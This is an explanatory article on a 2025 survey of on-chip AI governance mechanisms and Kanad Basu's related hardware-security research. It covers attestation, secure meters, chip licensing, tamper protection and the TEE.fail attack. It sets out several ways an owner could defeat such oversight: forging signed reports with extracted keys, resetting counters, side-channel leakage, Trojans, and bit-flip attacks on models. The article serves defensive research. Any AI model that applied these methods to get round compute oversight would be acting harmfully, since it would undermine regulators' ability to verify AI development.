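# Kanad Basu on whether on-chip AI governance mechanisms are feasible and can resist tampering

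## Basu, the 2025 paper and the mechanisms it assesses

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into AI hardware or its firmware that serve a policy purpose by reporting or limiting how people use the hardware. A regulator might use one to learn how much computation went into training a model, or to disable a smuggled chip. Any such use raises the question of whether an outsider can trust a chip to report on its owner. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine what that trust would require. Kanad Basu, a computer engineer who studies chip security, is one of the paper's ten authors.

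Chips attract interest partly because the alternatives are weak. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, says researchers cannot yet inspect a finished model well enough to prove to another party what goes on inside it, and identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and move anywhere, whereas chips are physical objects from a short supply chain, in which Nvidia dominates design and TSMC dominates fabrication. O'Gara and colleagues note that, as of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

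Some chips already enforce rules against their owners. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications. Nvidia has limited the cryptocurrency-mining performance of some gaming chips, according to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. These cases show that the building blocks work in commercial products, but only against mild opposition. A company or state that defeated the reporting function of its AI chips could gain an economic or military advantage, so it would spend more on trying than a phone owner who wants an unauthorised app.

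### Basu and the origin of the paper

Basu earned a first degree at Jadavpur University in India in 2007 and a doctorate at the University of Florida in 2012. According to IEEE's *Short Biography of Dr. Kanad Basu* (2022), the thesis was on post-silicon validation, the search for faults in a chip after manufacture, and on ways to let engineers see more of the chip's internal signals. Basu interned at Intel, worked at IBM and the design-software company Synopsys, and held a research post at New York University before joining the University of Texas at Dallas in 2019. Basu moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) as an associate professor in autumn 2025, according to RPI's *ECSE Welcomes New Faculty Members!* (2025), and leads the Trustworthy and Intelligent Embedded Systems lab there, which works on the reliability and security of hardware, including AI chips and quantum computers.

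Nearly all of Basu's published work is technical. Basu's faculty page at RPI lists about 150 journal and conference papers, and the 2025 paper is the only one about AI governance. The closest earlier paper, judging by its title, is *COPPTCHA* (2020), in which Basu and three colleagues used hardware-level activity to check compliance with COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. No statement on AI governance by Basu alone was found, so the 2025 paper is the only evidence found of Basu's view. Because its ten authors do not say who wrote which part, its judgements belong to all of them.

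The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. This was very probably the one that the Center for AI Safety (2024), an American non-profit, held on 15 August with 20 participants, including 14 hardware security professors. The Center was afterwards writing a white paper on the findings, and Will Hodgkins, a lead author of the 2025 paper, works there. A preprint of the 2025 paper followed in April of that year. On 19 July, O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk at the workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

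Hodgkins, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University and Gabriel Kulp of RAND and Oregon State University contributed equally as lead authors. The other authors are James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute and six university researchers, including Basu. The paper is a survey that describes earlier proposals, the technical design, possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism. It reports no experiments, such as building a prototype, attacking a real chip or measuring costs. The authors' statements about feasibility are expert judgement, and some of the proposals they assess are their own. Kulp led the RAND report that introduced the "fixed set" of chips described below, and Petrie designed the licensing scheme that the paper describes in most detail. The authors acknowledge that the survey is selective. It covers four mechanisms, while Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance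 of AI Compute*, sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce.

### How attestation works

Most of the mechanisms rely on attestation, a signed statement about a device's state or activity that an outsider can check. The statement is signed with a secret key held in the device. O'Gara and colleagues adapt their account of attestation from a January 2024 report, also from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). The procedure has four steps.

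1. The device creates two matching keys, ideally inside a dedicated security module. The private key stays in the device. The public key goes to the verifier, the outside party who will check the reports.
2. The device takes a measurement, for example of which firmware it is running or how many clock cycles it has completed.
3. The security module uses the private key to compute a signature from the measurement.
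4. The verifier receives the measurement and the signature, and checks one against the other with the public key.

The device sends a measurement *m* with a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The verifier computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if *s* matches that *m* under that key. If anyone alters even one digit of *m* in transit, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for a different measurement without the private key.

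A valid signature thus shows which key signed the figure and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the figure was right in the first place. O'Gara and colleagues note that the output of any cryptographic module is worthless if someone has corrupted the input, even when the module has worked perfectly. The key also needs protection, because an owner who can copy it out of the chip can put it in another machine and sign any figures they like. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer a key that the chip generates itself to one that a manufacturer generates elsewhere and copies in. They also want a registry that ties each public key to a record of who owns the chip.

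A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor meant to stop anyone, even the machine's operator, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Cloud companies already use TEEs to run customers' software without being able to read the customers' data. In a governance scheme, a TEE would shut the chip's owner out of the program that takes the measurements. The paper leaves open whether a TEE is necessary. A simple signing module and trustworthy counters might be enough, and the encryption that a TEE requires can slow AI workloads. Another option is a separate processor beside the AI chip. It is unclear how much of the chip such a monitor would need to see. A few activity counts would reveal little about the owner's work, while access to the chip's memory would allow a much better check but could leak far more.

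The counts come from meters. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use for debugging. These record memory accesses, arithmetic operations, data moving between chips and similar activity, but the user can reset them. A secure meter counts the same kinds of activity, but the user cannot reset or alter it. It also has to keep its value when the chip is off. Flash memory holds a value without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot save a running total of arithmetic operations at every step. The authors suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to write the last value when the power fails.

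All of this depends on a root of trust, a small component that every other security check on the device relies on to work correctly. One such check is secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, which tests the firmware's signature when the machine starts and refuses to run firmware that fails. Trusted firmware can then check the software that loads next, which can in turn check what loads after it. Nothing on the device checks the root itself, so an owner who subverts it could load firmware that reports false figures under a genuine signature.

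### The four mechanisms

Verifiable training and inference uses attestation to verify the work chips do, both when a developer trains a model and when people later run it. The simplest version is compute accounting, in which each chip signs a count of its operations so that the developer can show whether a training run crossed a legal threshold. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If a run of that size were spread evenly over 100,000 chips, each would count only 10^21 operations, so a verifier would have to add up the reports from every chip to learn the total. Workload classification would go further and distinguish AI training from other computing by outward signs such as the number of chips, their steady high utilisation and the traffic between them. A developer could obscure these signs by adding irrelevant computation. Detailed workload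 verification, the most ambitious version, would establish a fact about the model or its data, such as that the training set contained no material on building weapons. With a TEE, an auditor could run a confidential test without seeing the model, and the developer could not see the test and prepare for it.

A developer could report signed counts from half of a cluster and leave out the rest. Verifiable cluster configuration would prove which chips worked together, and a stricter form would also prevent an owner from connecting too many. In the fixed-set design, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is too slow for ordinary large-scale training. In the adjustable-cap design, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them, and connects to no more than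 a set number. Only a regulator or another trusted party can change that number. Encrypting the traffic between chips is one way to build such limits, because whoever hands out the decryption keys controls how many chips can work together.

The fixed set is poorly suited to large clusters, because their operators must regularly replace failed chips. Both designs also assume that frontier training needs fast links. Developers are learning to train across slow links, and O'Gara and colleagues expect progress on this to weaken cluster limits and workload reports most, and location checks and licences much less.

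Location verification would prove roughly where a chip is, so that an exporter or owner could show it had not gone to a country under US export controls. GPS signals can be spoofed, so the main proposal relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds places the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. Longview Philanthropy is looking for a margin of error of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, which would be precise enough in most cases but not for a data centre near a border.

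An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat an inconclusive result as a failed one. Speeding up the reply is a more serious threat. Regulators may allow for detours and congestion in internet traffic when they convert delays into distances, and an owner with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. The proposed defence is to use many servers and many measurements, which makes it hard to maintain a consistent false position.

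Offline licensing would restrict the chip directly, letting it run at full capacity only while it holds a signed, expiring licence. The licensor signs the licence and the chip checks it, the reverse of attestation. In Petrie's design, each licence carries one chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of work it permits. The chip tests the signature against a copy of the licensor's public key in memory that the owner cannot modify, which rules out forgeries. It also rejects licences issued for other chips, so that one licence cannot serve a whole cluster, and serial numbers it has already used. A meter then tracks consumption, preferably in clock cycles, which Petrie favours because they are fairly easy to count securely and are a good proxy for the arithmetic that training requires. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence.

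Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its processors. CNAS proposed operating licences for AI chips to deal with owners who had acquired a chip in breach of export controls or who refused a legally required verification. Longview Philanthropy suggests combining the licences with location verification, so that chips in restricted countries get no renewals. If an owner stops answering under a pure reporting scheme, the chip still works and the regulator needs another way to apply pressure. Under licensing, the owner loses full use of the chip when the current licence expires, provided that the meter and the throttle are still intact.

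## Physical tampering by the owner of the chip

Signed reports, meters and licences all fail if the owner of a chip can open the machine and alter them, or copy out the secret key. O'Gara and colleagues approach this problem by asking who the attacker would be. Most work on chip security has tried to protect the user from outsiders who want to steal secrets or take control of the machine. But a mechanism that checks whether the owner is obeying a rule gives the owner a reason to attack it. The owner also keeps the chip in their own building, where they can take servers apart unsupervised and ruin a few chips while learning how to defeat the rest. The makers of existing TEEs did not design them to withstand a dishonest operator whom nobody inspects. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that researchers must retest existing components on the assumption that the owner is the attacker, and strengthen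 or replace those that fail.

How much physical tampering matters depends on how freely the owner can act. Many AI chips sit in the data centres of cloud companies, whose customers never touch them, and a national regulator can send inspectors. The paper therefore borrows three adversarial settings from the 2024 CNAS report. In the minimal setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In the covert setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In the open setting, they spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A cloud company tempted to under-report its computing might belong to the minimal setting, a state secretly breaking a treaty to the covert one, and a state running smuggled chips to the open one. A seal that reveals tampering could deter the company and perhaps the treaty state, but not the state with smuggled chips.

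Some attacks are getting cheaper as prices fall for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. Chipmakers need similar tools to find faults in their own products. But circuits are getting smaller and chips have more layers of metal, so the right spot is harder to find and reach. O'Gara and colleagues give no figures showing which trend has the larger effect.

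### What the protections do and what they need

The paper separates four terms that policy proposals often blur:

- **Tamper-proof** means that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper. A candidate is an enclosure that detects any attempted breach by itself and reacts in time.
- **Tamper-resistant** means that tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can pay, but not all. Manufacturers could embed components in a material that is difficult to work with, which would make it expensive to modify devices in bulk.
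- **Tamper-evident** means that an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice tampering, though nothing prevents it. An example is a mounting that shows whether someone has taken the parts apart and put them back together.
- **Tamper-respondent** means that the device reacts when it detects tampering, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

Whether something is tamper-proof depends on which attackers are relevant. An enclosure that no company could afford to defeat might count as tamper-proof for a domestic law but only as tamper-resistant for a treaty between rival states.

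The more ambitious defences start with an enclosure that can sense a breach. Its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. Another design sends radio waves around the inside and monitors their reflections, which a hole would alter. Active sensing needs constant power, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the machine before opening it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure that lasts through shipping, storage and reboots. A larger battery could also sit outside. If someone removed it, smaller ones inside would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance.

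A physical unclonable function (PUF) can protect the device without a battery. When the machine starts, a circuit measures tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure and uses them to derive a key, which decrypts information the device needs. If someone has cut the enclosure, the measurements change, the circuit derives the wrong key and the information stays unreadable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running chip would need active sensing as well. The key must also protect something the owner cannot get elsewhere. If it protects only the firmware, a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that unlocks every chip.

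After detecting tampering, a device can delete information, as some commercial security modules already do, or disable the chip, which is harder. A chip that has lost its signing key can no longer produce valid reports, but it can still train models unless it needs that key to start. To disable the chip, the device could blow fuses that hold essential calibration values. It could also destroy the silicon, for example by using energy stored in a capacitor to ignite a thin reactive layer on the surface.

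Attackers also need time to study a design. The authors assume that AI chips last about three years, or that operators upgrade every two, so attackers must start again whenever a new generation fixes the old flaws. If manufacturers also varied their designs, a successful attack would work on only a fraction of chips. Both ideas help less against a covert attacker who keeps a flaw secret, because the manufacturer might carry it over into the next generation. Each generation also remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Petrie and Aarne cite.

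### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Engineers have decades of experience with tamper protection, but mostly on smart cards, microcontrollers and small security modules. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. An enclosure has to let out the heat without giving an attacker a way in. It also keeps technicians away from parts that fail, which is a serious drawback in a large cluster. The separate pieces of silicon add weak points, because an attacker may be able to take a product apart and reassemble it without breaching any single chip. In November 2023 there were reports of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Components that check each other's identity and stop working in the wrong combination would make such rebuilding harder.

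It is unclear whether even the best existing modules would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM module. The two companies publish little about how the protections work.

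A sensitive enclosure will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose each chip's enclosure raised one every ten years, an invented rate that would be tolerable for a single machine. A cluster of 16,384 chips would then have four or five false alarms a day. Each could interrupt a training run, and if the response destroyed the chip, the operator would lose more than 1,600 chips a year. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but make tampering easier. Petrie and Aarne accordingly list a low false-alarm rate among their design goals, though they set no numerical target.

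### How many chips an attacker must defeat

The cost of defeating one chip says little about the cost of defeating a whole scheme. Take an invented cluster of 16,384 chips in 64 pods of 256, and suppose that compromising one chip costs $20,000. If every chip needs its own licence, an owner who wants to run the whole cluster without licences must defeat all of them:

16,384 × $20,000 = $327.7 million

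Now suppose that the rule instead limits fast connections between pods. O'Gara and colleagues point out that each pod could train its own copy of the model on different data, with a few compromised devices passing the averaged updates from pod to pod. If one such device per pod is enough, the bill is:

64 × $20,000 = $1.28 million

The chips are equally hard to break in both cases, but the second attack costs 256 times less. The example assumes that one device can carry a pod's traffic fast enough and that every chip costs the same to break. In practice the first chip would probably cost the most, because the attacker has to develop the method on it. A scheme's resistance to tampering therefore depends heavily on how many devices an attacker must defeat, and a designer can sometimes raise that number more easily than strengthen each enclosure.

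### TEE.fail

In October 2025, six months after the preprint appeared, an attack called TEE.fail tested the argument about existing protections. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker has to attach a device to the machine and control its operating system, and an owner can do both. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000 for this type of attack. The researchers consider the attack within reach of hobbyists.

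On Intel machines, the attack defeated both SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, they could sign false reports for computers with no protection. On AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

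The researchers defeated Nvidia's confidential computing system for AI chips without attacking the Nvidia chip itself. The system depends on a TEE in the server's main processor, so forged reports from the processor undermined it too. The researchers presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running AI workloads outside any TEE. If a regulator relied on the same arrangement, a developer could presumably present a valid certificate for one workload while running another. The researchers needed to compromise only one Intel machine, because its key could sign false reports for any number of others.

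Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on 28 October, lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors as affected and maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says the company plans no fix because it also considers these attacks out of scope. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. His objection concerns why customers want the product rather than what the companies undertook to protect. For AI governance, the companies' answer is more informative because it confirms that they did not build these TEEs to resist the machine's owner.

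A quick fix is unlikely. Server processors use weaker memory encryption than Intel's earlier PC chips because the weaker form can cover a terabyte of memory, while the older one covered 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot change this with an update to current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

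Some users of TEEs have responded by accepting reports only from machines in trusted cloud data centres. That works for a customer who trusts the cloud company, but not for a regulator or treaty partner who suspects the operator. TEE.fail exploited data that the processor sends to separate memory modules. A small monitor that kept its data and keys on its own chip would probably not be exposed to this attack, although an attacker could still try other attacks.

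### Designs meant to withstand a state

Some researchers have designed hardware that a hostile owner, even a state, could not easily defeat. Petrie, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has worked on two such designs. Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG has a secure enclosure around the hardware and a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. It can certify, without revealing the model, that a training run followed the rules. The guarantee processor's design would be open to inspection, and only an agreed group of parties could change the rules. For stronger guarantees, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so its checks would not rely on the chip's own reports.

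Petrie and Aarne say the protection an enclosure must provide depends on the promise it supports. To verify what a developer has already done, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave evidence. To support a promise about the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seals and keep using the chip.

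A flexHEG depends heavily on one enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead spreads the defence across thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as part of the chip's addition or data routing. As in Petrie's offline licensing scheme, that operation stops when a signed licence runs out, but here each block checks its own licence. A block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so the owner cannot use a licence twice. The block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on.

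An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main version, the chip holds only a public key, so there is no secret to steal, unlike in TEE.fail. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. He mainly considers a secret non-state project with a $1 billion budget, which could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Resisting an openly hostile state is the more ambitious goal. Petrie works through the possible attacks on paper, but nobody has tested the design on a manufactured chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against leaks and deliberately induced faults. Ansari also notes that the guarantee processor in a flexHEG is a single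 point of failure, and that nobody has established how much it would slow the chip.

### Ansari's case for evidence of tampering

Ansari doubts that hardware has to withstand tampering by a state, and sorts attackers by what they can realistically do. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or disguise their workloads, and existing techniques can in principle deal with both. Well-resourced non-state groups could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but Ansari argues that even they could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces. Inspectors might find these traces by examining the hardware, cutting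 open sample chips or checking chips against a registry.

Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with inspections and remote surveillance. It cannot switch off a country's reactors, and it inspects with states' consent. The comparison suits a treaty whose members want to stay in it and would suffer if caught cheating, but not smuggled chips that no inspector can reach or a state that has decided to leave. Petrie and Aarne also accept tamper evidence for verifying past conduct, so the two approaches are closer than they seem. They differ mainly on whether governments need hardware that still works against an owner who has stopped cooperating.

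Ansari's argument about scale is weaker because some attacks need only a few devices. In the invented cluster above, the owner had to compromise 64 of 16,384 chips. An inspector who examined 100 chips at random, and always recognised tampering, would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the 64. The inspector would have to examine about 750 chips for a 95% chance. If the owner had tampered with every chip, the first one examined would reveal it. An attack that needs few devices is therefore cheaper to carry out and harder to catch. O'Gara and colleagues also doubt that inspections can be thorough enough on their own, and would rather prevent tampering where possible.

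Random inspection would be more useful if it focused on the most important devices, such as those linking one pod to another. It would still miss a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Such a backdoor could be in every chip in a production run before any owner had opened a machine.

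## Side channels, firmware attacks and supply-chain threats

A chip can mislead a regulator even if its enclosure is undamaged. Its secret key may leak through its power consumption, its firmware may report false figures, or someone may have added a backdoor before the owner bought it. Basu's technical papers deal with all three threats, but any lesson drawn from them for AI governance is an inference.

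### Side channels

A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power use or timing, from which an observer can infer a secret. Power use can reveal a secret key because transistors draw a burst of current when they switch, and which ones switch during encryption or signing depends partly on the key. An attacker needs power recordings from many operations and some knowledge of the data involved. They can then guess a small part of the key and check whether the recordings fit the guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, but testing each of its 16 bytes separately takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

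An owner who extracted a signing key this way could sign false reports without breaking a seal, so an inspector might find no sign of tampering. A licence check is less vulnerable to this attack, because the chip needs only the licensor's public key.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss side channels briefly. They favour keeping the key in a small, separate security module, where flaws in the main processor are less likely to expose it. They also suggest that TEEs should not share resources such as cache memory with the rest of the chip, since attackers often exploit shared resources. Defences will have to keep improving, because attackers now use machine learning to defeat established defences.

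Much of the earlier work on power leakage examined finished chips, where fixing a fault can mean an expensive redesign. *SCAR* (Srivastava, Das and colleagues, 2023), which Basu co-wrote, looks for leaks in the design code instead. It turns the code into a graph of small blocks and records seven features of each, including how many paths link the block to the key and how many bits flip in a simulation. A neural network then labels each block as leaky or not.

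The researchers trained the network on one design for the AES cipher and tested it on seven others, covering AES and four other encryption schemes. It correctly labelled 88.9% to 94.5% of the blocks. In one AES design, it missed about 11% of the leaky blocks. An attacker may need only one leak, so SCAR could help a designer find weak points but could not certify that none remain.

The evidence is also more about power use than stolen keys. Srivastava and colleagues took the "leaky" training labels from earlier research on which parts of AES are vulnerable. They then confirmed that the lines of code SCAR flagged used the most power, but reported no attempt to extract a key.

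SCAR also uses a language model to rewrite leaky lines with a random mask, a number that hides the real values during a calculation. The rewritten lines need checking, because one published example masks two numbers and multiplies them but shows no step to correct the result. Masking 2 and 4 with 1 gives 3 and 5, whose product is 15 instead of 8.

### Reducing leakage with PoSyn

Srivastava, Miftah and colleagues (2025), in *PoSyn*, also with Basu, tried to reduce leakage during synthesis, the stage at which software converts design code into standard circuit cells. Different combinations of cells can do the same logical job with different patterns of power use. Ordinary synthesis software chooses among them mainly for size and speed. For the vulnerable parts of a design, PoSyn chooses the combinations with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each is:

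C = Σ (α × SV / DS + β × IO × Cap + γ × F × DS)

The sum runs over the cells in the combination. SV is 1 if that part of the design handles secrets and 0 otherwise. DS is the cell's driving strength, or how much current it can supply, and Cap is its capacitance. IO is the number of intensive operations, and F is the number of other components the signal feeds. The designer sets the weights α, β and γ.

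This formula is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement of leakage. Srivastava and colleagues say that weaker cells are safer for secrets because they draw smaller bursts of current, yet the first term favours stronger cells. Their security proof has a gap too. It defines leakage as

I(K, L) = H(K) − H(K | L)

which is how much the power recording L reduces an observer's uncertainty about the key K. The proof then argues that minimising the cost drives this quantity towards zero. That assumes a lower cost always means less leakage, and even the cheapest available circuit may still leak.

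The simulated attacks are better evidence. On one AES design, the stronger of two attacks succeeded in 75% of attempts against the ordinary circuit and 8% against the PoSyn version. For RSA, which can also produce signatures and is therefore closer to attestation, the success rate fell from 65% to 21%. The protection made the circuits slower, lengthening their critical delay by 4% to 22%. Each experiment used 4,000 simulated power recordings, and the researchers did not test a manufactured chip.

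At best, PoSyn reduced the stronger attack's success rate to 6%, which might still not stop a patient owner. If attempts were independent and the attacker could recognise the right key, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.94^n, or about 50% after 11 attempts and 95% after 49. Srivastava and colleagues note that attacks on the ordinary circuits could succeed every time with many more measurements, but they give no such figure for the protected circuits.

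They also assumed an outside attacker who could see only power use. The owner of an AI chip could measure electromagnetic emissions and timing as well, and keep trying for months. The chip's other activity might make the key's signal harder to isolate, but nobody in these studies measured that. PoSyn is attractive for governance mainly because the protection is part of the circuit, so it does not need the owner's cooperation. It would most plausibly be used in the small signing module, which is much more like the circuits the researchers tested than a whole AI chip is.

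### Firmware and meters

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls how it runs. Secure boot should stop an owner from loading altered firmware that reports false figures, but O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question how well existing secure boot implementations would protect a governance mechanism.

Users can reset ordinary performance counters, so an owner could tamper with the count without altering the firmware. If a developer reset the counters halfway through a training run, the final count would cover only the second half, but its signature would still be genuine. A secure meter prevents such resets, but the count also needs protection on its way to the signing module.

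If a meter saves its total only once an hour and has no backup capacitor, an owner could also cheat it by repeatedly cutting the power after 59 minutes, erasing the record of that activity each time. The meter could counter this by adding a full hour to its total every time the chip starts. For rare events such as licence activations, O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning a tiny fuse each time, since a burnt fuse cannot be restored. Metering several quantities at once would also help, because a false figure for one might contradict the others.

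Licences that expire on a set date also need a trustworthy clock. Without one, an owner could stockpile licences and use them all at once. The owner might try to slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply, so the chip would need sensors to detect either.

Basu has worked on performance counters since at least 2020. RPI's list of his publications includes papers on detecting malware from counter readings, hardware-assisted detection of altered firmware in small electricity networks, and defending malware detectors against evasion. Such detectors look for the pattern of hardware activity that a program produces.

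The 2020 paper *COPPTCHA* used hardware readings to check compliance with the children's privacy law COPPA. That law puts duties on companies that run apps and websites, so a phone's owner has little reason to falsify its readings. An AI developer under investigation would have a strong reason to falsify them, and the counters would be in its own machines.

### Counters inside an AI chip

Basu's most recent work on counters puts them inside an AI chip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for bit-flip attacks, in which someone corrupts a model by changing individual bits of its stored weights. The counters record statistics about each layer of the model, such as how many of its outputs are close to zero. A small neural network on the chip compares these with the model's normal behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop part of the chip.

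Detection accuracy reached 98% for image models and ranged from 74% to 95% for language models. The monitor would add less than 4% to the area of a small AI chip, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time it takes to produce a result. However, the accuracy figures come from a larger detector that the researchers ran in software on a graphics processor, while the area, energy and time figures come from a smaller version designed for the chip. The study therefore does not show that a single design achieves both that accuracy and that low overhead.

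As with enclosures, false alarms would add up across a large cluster. The false-alarm rate was roughly 3% to 4% with one to eight random bit flips. A governance monitor with a 3% rate would produce about 490 false alarms if it checked every chip in a 16,384-chip cluster once.

Rahaman and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew which statistics the monitor used and tried to keep them normal. Detection accuracy was still at least 93.8%. These attackers had to damage the model while hiding the damage. A developer disguising a training run would have more freedom, because it could add any irrelevant computation it had the budget for.

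Only trusted firmware, not an ordinary user, can disable the counters or change their settings. The monitor sends only its verdict, and sometimes the number of the affected layer, off the chip, because the raw readings could expose details of the model or its inputs.

But the design assumes that the attacker cannot run code in the trusted firmware or physically probe the chip. A cloud customer may be unable to do either, but an owner could attempt both. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over the firmware, the monitor is no more secure than the rest of the machine. A version used for governance would need protection against probing and firmware that the owner could not replace.

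In *AttentionBreaker* (2025), Rahaman, Basu and colleagues report that a bit-flip attack can ruin the performance of a billion-parameter language model by altering fewer than ten bits. Such an attack threatens the model's integrity, but the finding does not show whether an owner could defeat a meter, a licence or a signed report.

### Trojans and compromised design tools

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. In a governance scheme, a Trojan might make a meter undercount, reveal the signing key or let the chip run without a licence. Rahaman and colleagues accept that a Trojan could bypass any monitor on the same chip, including their own. Owners usually buy finished chips, so to insert a Trojan they would need help from a factory, a supplier of design software or a rogue employee, which a state might be able to arrange.

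Smaller circuits and extra metal layers hinder attackers, but O'Gara and colleagues note that they also make Trojans harder for inspectors to find. This probably favours insiders, because someone working on the design may know exactly where the meter is, while an inspector has to search for an unknown change. Complexity is therefore a better defence against an owner who has only the finished chip than against an insider.

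If every chip in a production run contained the same Trojan, inspectors could sample any of them, but they would find it hard to recognise a small alteration among billions of transistors.

Basu has studied how Trojans could enter the electronics supply chain through design software (*CAD-Base*, 2019) and how to find them by inspecting circuit layouts (*A Needle in the Haystack*, 2024).

To reduce leakage, Srivastava and colleagues' PoSyn changed between 10% and 35% of the cells in the circuits tested, compared with ordinary synthesis, while preserving their logical function. A compromised design tool could presumably increase leakage in the same way, making a signing key easier to steal without adding any suspicious function. Synthesis software that hasn't been compromised can also do harm, because it sometimes removes protective circuits that appear redundant.

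The timing of an inspection determines what it can find. Checking the layout before manufacture cannot reveal a change the factory makes later. Comparing the finished chip with the layout could reveal that change, but would miss a Trojan that a compromised tool had already put in the layout, because the Trojan would appear in both.

### Formal verification and fuzzing

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property in every case the proof covers. For a meter, one such property is that the count never falls:

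count(*t* + 1) ≥ count(*t*)

Trying to prove this would expose counter overflow, which a designer might overlook. A 32-bit counter that recorded every cycle of a one-gigahertz clock would return to zero after about 4.3 seconds (2^32 / 10^9), while a 64-bit counter would take about 585 years.

O'Gara and colleagues think it would probably be infeasible to verify every component under all relevant conditions, and suggest focusing on the most critical ones. A signing module is a good candidate because it is small and simple, and a proof could rule out some known types of attack. Verifying a TEE would be more ambitious. Checking components separately would not be enough, because some weaknesses arise from how the layers of a system interact, including those exploited by the processor attacks Spectre and Meltdown.

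A proof also covers only the properties included in it. Srivastava and colleagues used standard industry software to check that PoSyn's circuits were logically equivalent to the original code. Ordinary synthesis aims to preserve the same logic, yet the simulated attacks succeeded far more often against its circuits. A check of logical function therefore cannot show that a key is safe from power analysis. A proof about a design also cannot show that the factory followed the design.

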